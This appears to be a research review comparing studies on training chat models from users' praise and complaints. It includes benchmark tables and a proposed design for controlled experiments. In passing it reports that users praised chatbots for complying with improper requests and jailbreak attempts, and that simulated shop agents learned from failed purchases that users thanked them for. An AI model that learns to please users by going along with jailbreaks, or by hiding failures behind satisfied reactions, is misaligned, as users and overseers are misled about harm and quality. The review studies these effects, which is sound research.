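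Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) report the main sceptical result in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They studied two collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS). WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT models in return for the chat logs, so it mostly reflects everyday use. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people test and compare models.

### What users praise

The researchers read 109 conversations and marked every user message after the first as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. On a shared sample, two of them agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. (Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.)

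GPT-4o-mini did much worse at the same task, even with examples in its prompt. It labeled 55% of messages correctly. Its negative-feedback labels were correct only 30% of the time, and its positive-feedback labels only 26%. The paper's separate figures for detecting feedback of either kind are inconsistent with these, but also poor. They show that the model found 36% of the feedback, and that 61% of the messages it marked as feedback contained any. A dialogue model trained on such labels learns partly from messages that contained no feedback.

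Liu and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to collect larger samples. From each collection they took 1,000 requests that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 random ones. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic. The researchers read some of these and found that people tended to praise the chatbot for going along with improper ones.

In LMSYS, many of the praised replies answered jailbreak attempts, which are requests designed to get a model past its safety training. Requests that led to praise also met fewer criteria for a good prompt, such as being specific or requiring knowledge of a subject. They scored 0.18 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.23 for those that led to complaints and 0.31 for random ones. In WildChat, requests that led to praise scored slightly higher than random ones (0.33 against 0.31), mainly because far more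 of them required creativity.

Refusals made up less than 3% of replies in every group and weren't noticeably more common before complaints, so most complaints are about something else. However, WildReward showed that a few hundred labels on refusals can change how a reward model scores all refusals.

### Four ways to train on the logs

Liu and colleagues compared four ways of using the logs, each with 20,000 conversations:

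1. KTO trained the model on the original replies, treating praised ones as good and those that drew complaints as bad.
2. GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies to random requests, and the model learned to reproduce them.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies to requests that had led to complaints, without seeing the complaints.
4. GPT-4o-mini saw the old reply and the complaint, and wrote a new reply that took the complaint into account.

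The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, and GPT-4 graded the models' answers on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, each with a follow-up, and scores run up to 10. WildBench consists of longer requests from real users, and its scores can be negative.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
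|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS: KTO | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| LMSYS: random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: requests with complaints | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: rewrites using the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat: KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| WildChat: random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat: requests with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
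| WildChat: rewrites using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training Vicuna with KTO did little to improve its MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score. The inaccurate labels may partly explain these results, so they are weak evidence against training on correctly labeled praise and complaints.

Vicuna got its best MT-Bench scores after training on replies rewritten using the user's complaint. On WildBench, both models scored lower with these rewrites than with either of the other two sets of new replies, in both data collections. With WildChat data, Mistral scored 56.2 after training on new replies to random requests and 31.8 after training on the rewrites. Choosing requests that had led to complaints, without using the complaints to write the new replies, helped Vicuna on MT-Bench but hurt Mistral, and it never beat choosing requests at random on WildBench.

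One possible reason is that the rewrites respond to feedback the user gave only after the original request. Suppose someone asks whether the rice is safe, gets the full warning and complains, "Too long, just yes or no." The rewrite is "No." The model then learns to answer the original question in one word, though the user hadn't yet asked for that. Guessing what users usually want can help with short, vague requests. But WildBench requests average 499 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench, and people who write that much have usually said what they want. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but didn't test it.

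A reward model's comparisons of the new replies fit this account. Given only the original request, it preferred the rewrite to a reply written without the complaint 19% of the time for LMSYS and 9% for WildChat. When it was also given the complaint, the figures rose to 48% and 44%, so it still didn't favour the rewrites.

### Faults that a judge misses

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) conclude that complaints are useful and that automatic judges miss the benefit. They first tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in strong answers to 500 difficult questions, making four faulty versions of each answer. In one example, it removes a condition from a database command, so that the command deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini also wrote a short complaint about each error, like one a user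 might type.

A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had fixed the fault. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

In a second test, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged which of the two revisions was better without seeing the complaint. The last column of the table covers only the cases in which the revision made with the complaint fixed the fault and the other revision did not.

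| Faults and revising model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge chose the fixed reply in deciding cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% of 205 |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% of 574 |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

Complaints helped in every row of the table. Even the single word "wrong" raised the share of planted errors that Gemini fixed by about 3 percentage points. But the judge often preferred the reply that still contained the fault. With real complaints and Gemini's revisions, it did so in 63% of the deciding cases, and it rated the rest of its misses as ties.

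Don-Yehiya and colleagues propose that models can't easily recognise a correction they couldn't have made themselves. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions. It picked the corrected reply 88% of the time when it could fix the same error without help, and 72% of the time when it needed the user's complaint. Revisions made without a complaint also changed style more often, and the judge seemed to favour the more polished style.

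### How far this answers the sceptics

The results for planted errors are convincing. Human annotators confirmed that 92% of a sample of the altered answers were wrong, and they agreed closely with the judge about which revisions had fixed the error (kappa 0.81).

The judge and the annotator agreed much less on real complaints, with a kappa of 0.24 on 63 examples. If each had counted 60% of replies as fixed, they would have agreed on 52% by chance, and this kappa would mean they agreed on about 64%. The deciding cases depend on these verdicts, so some of the "truly fixed" replies may not have been fixed.

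Random errors probably explain few of the deciding cases, because they would also produce cases in the opposite direction, where only the revision made without the complaint counts as a fix. The published rates imply about 25 of those for Gemini, compared with 215 deciding cases. But the same pattern could appear if the judge too readily accepted any reply that visibly responds to the complaint.

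The two tests also measure different things. The judge decides whether a fault is fixed by comparing the revision with the complaint, and only one of the two revisions was written with the complaint available. This is fair for a planted error because the complaint is right by design. But a real user can be mistaken or ask for something that wasn't in the original request, and a judge who sees only the request may then be right to prefer the other reply.

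The researchers tried to exclude such cases by having Gemini 3 Flash set aside complaints that would matter only to the person who made them. If the user in the rice example adds that the rice is for a dog, a reply about dogs suits that user but is worse for most people who ask the same question. Gemini set aside 52% of the complaints, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. The benefit on real data therefore applies only to the remaining 48% of complaints.

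Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model either. They expect their findings to carry over to training, but a trained model must answer new questions without a complaint to read. Liu and colleagues used the same judge and grading prompt for both benchmarks, yet the complaint-based rewrites mostly raised scores on one and lowered them on the other, so the judge's blindness also can't easily explain all their results. The judge might be blind mainly on WildBench's harder questions, as the theory would predict, but nobody has had people regrade those answers.

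### WildFeedback

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on WildChat feedback and reported consistent gains. They used GPT-4o to find signs of user satisfaction or dissatisfaction, which appeared in about 13% of 148,715 conversations. Its labels agreed fairly well with human experts' labels for satisfaction (kappa 0.69) and less well for dissatisfaction (0.50). They then used GPT-4o to summarise what each user wanted, such as short and direct answers.

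The researchers made preference pairs in two ways. In the first, the rejected reply was the one the user had complained about, and GPT-4o wrote the chosen reply with the summary in its prompt. This gave 20,281 pairs. In the second, the model to be trained wrote both replies, with the summary in its prompt only for the chosen one. The researchers kept a pair only if a judge found that the chosen reply suited the user's wishes better, which left 9,000 to 12,000 pairs per model.

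For comparison, the same models were also trained on requests from UltraFeedback, which contains no user reactions. The same writers produced the replies, and GPT-4o picked the better ones. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before | UltraFeedback, own replies | WildFeedback, own replies | UltraFeedback, GPT-4o's replies | WildFeedback, GPT-4o's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
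| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 27.2% | 29.0% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9% | 28.8% | 30.1% | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 28.7% | 38.3% | 42.6% | 40.6% | 39.4% |

WildFeedback beat UltraFeedback in five of the six comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.3 points, and trailed by 1.2 points in the other. Most of the improvement over the original models also appeared without user feedback. The remaining advantage might come from users' requests rather than their reactions, because WildChat's conversations differ from UltraFeedback's prompts. To separate the two, Shi and colleagues would have needed a third dataset with the same WildChat requests but with replies written without the summaries.

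On WildChat requests from users whose conversations weren't in the training data, Llama 3 trained on GPT-4o's WildFeedback replies beat the version trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8% of the time. When the judge was also given a summary of the user's wishes, the win rate rose to 50.8%, which supports the argument that judges miss some of what users care about. However, the judge agreed with human experts only 57% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time.

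### A model that rewrites its own replies

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) kept the users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B. When the user's next message contained feedback, the same Llama model, rather than a stronger one, revised its reply. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer the revision. The training prompt also included a summary of the user's preferences, drawn from their earlier conversations.

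In a control run, Llama wrote the preferred replies without the old reply or the feedback. The first score column of the table comes from a test on 100 WildChat users with long histories. OpenAI's o3 model predicted whether each user would prefer the trained model's reply to ChatGPT's original one.

| Training | Predicted user preference | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
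| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Replies written from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites using the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

The feedback added 5.7 points on the user test, but only 0.5 and 1.2 points on the two standard benchmarks. When the models also had a summary of the user's preferences, the advantage on the user test grew to 7.6 points. These results are consistent with feedback mainly teaching a model what particular users want, which standard benchmarks don't measure.

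These complaints were about ChatGPT's replies, so some probably didn't fit the replies that Llama revised. Jin and colleagues also filtered the data, using a reward model to discard revisions that scored lower than the original reply and further rules to remove poor prompts. The gain over the starting model on the user test was 23.4 points with this filtering and only 2.5 without it.

That may explain part of the conflict with Liu and colleagues, who didn't filter their rewrites this way. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, while Jin and colleagues found that DPO on the pairs worked better than fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone. Neither difference explains why the rewrites were worse than replies written from scratch, since Liu and colleagues trained on both in the same way.

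Ten people also compared the models' replies, judging 50 each. They preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. They didn't compare it with the control model, so this result doesn't show how much the feedback contributed.

Jin and colleagues also tested feedback on mathematics, using simulated users that pointed to the first wrong step in a solution. Training on the resulting revisions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The error locations came from human annotations, so the simulated users were more reliable than most real users would be. The experiment had no control in which the model revised its solutions without being told where the error was.

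### Gains from feedback and gains from a better writer

Comparing a trained model only with its starting version combines several effects. The controls make it possible to separate three of them:

total gain = (gain from new replies to random requests) + (effect of choosing requests that drew complaints) + (effect of using what the complaints say)

The next table applies this to four of the results above. Jin and colleagues did not run a control with random requests, so the table combines the first two effects into one figure for their experiments.

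| Experiment | New replies | Choosing requests with complaints | Using the complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: Vicuna, LMSYS, MT-Bench | +0.28 | +0.16 | +0.15 | +0.59 |
| Liu and colleagues: Mistral, WildChat, WildBench | +75.2 | −4.5 | −19.9 | +50.8 |
| Jin and colleagues: predicted user preference | +13.8 | (included in new replies) | +5.7 | +19.5 |
| Jin and colleagues: AlpacaEval 2 | +13.8 | (included in new replies) | +0.5 | +14.3 |

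Training on GPT-4o-mini's replies to random requests raised the score by 75 points, and both uses of the complaints lowered it. Without controls, the second row would look like a gain of 51 points from user feedback.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, point out that logs from other companies' models make it hard to distinguish distillation (training one model on another's replies) from learning through feedback. In their method, the base model itself extracts rules from users' complaints and revises its own replies. They note that even then, the model can't tell a valuable correction from noise if the feedback differs greatly from what it would have predicted. They therefore train a separate add-on to criticise a draft, which the unchanged base model then revises, rather than training the model to answer directly from such feedback.

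Even when the model being trained writes its own revisions, filtering them with a reward model introduces judgements from the reward model's training data, so the control needs the same filter. The self-distillation method described earlier uses neither a separate writer nor a reward model.

### What a fair test needs

A developer could settle much of the dispute by training four copies of one model on equal numbers of examples, with the same writer, filter and training method:

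1. new replies to random requests
2. new replies to requests that drew complaints
3. revisions of the replies that drew complaints, made without reading the complaint
4. revisions made with the complaint

The third copy matters because a model may improve a reply just by trying again. Liu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues compared revisions with replies written from scratch, so their figures for using the complaint include any effect of seeing the old reply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the better control but didn't train on it. The copies should also train on equal numbers of examples. If a filter discards half of the revisions and the other copies' training sets aren't halved to match, the developer won't know whether quality or quantity made the difference.

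Raters should compare the final models without knowing which is which. If they prefer one model 55% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 800 independent comparisons. For long technical answers, raters also need expertise and time to check facts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people compare the two revisions on a small scale, but found the task too difficult because the answers were long and covered many subjects. Planted errors would help because raters could check one known point in each answer.

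Outside raters can only guess what the original user wanted. Developers could show both models' replies to the person who complained and ask which one solves the problem. They could also assign the models at random to new users to test whether what the model learned helps other people. Meta's public test of BlenderBot 3x compared it only with the original model, so it couldn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

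Users can be satisfied with a failure they can't see, so a test also needs tasks with a known outcome. *Learning through Discernment* describes such a test with simulated users. A small Qwen model worked in an online shop and trained every night on the purchases that seemed to have gone well. After 14 days, it scored 63 out of 100 on new shopping tasks with purchases selected by their true outcomes, 42 with the users' stated verdicts, 27 with its own judgments, and 14 with no training.

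When the simulated users were more polite, a model that interpreted their reactions sometimes mistook thanks for approval. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, when they had trained on one to three failed purchases for which the user had thanked the assistant. In a customer service test, the customers couldn't see whether the assistant had changed their booking or order. A better version of the model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it chose for training were still failures.
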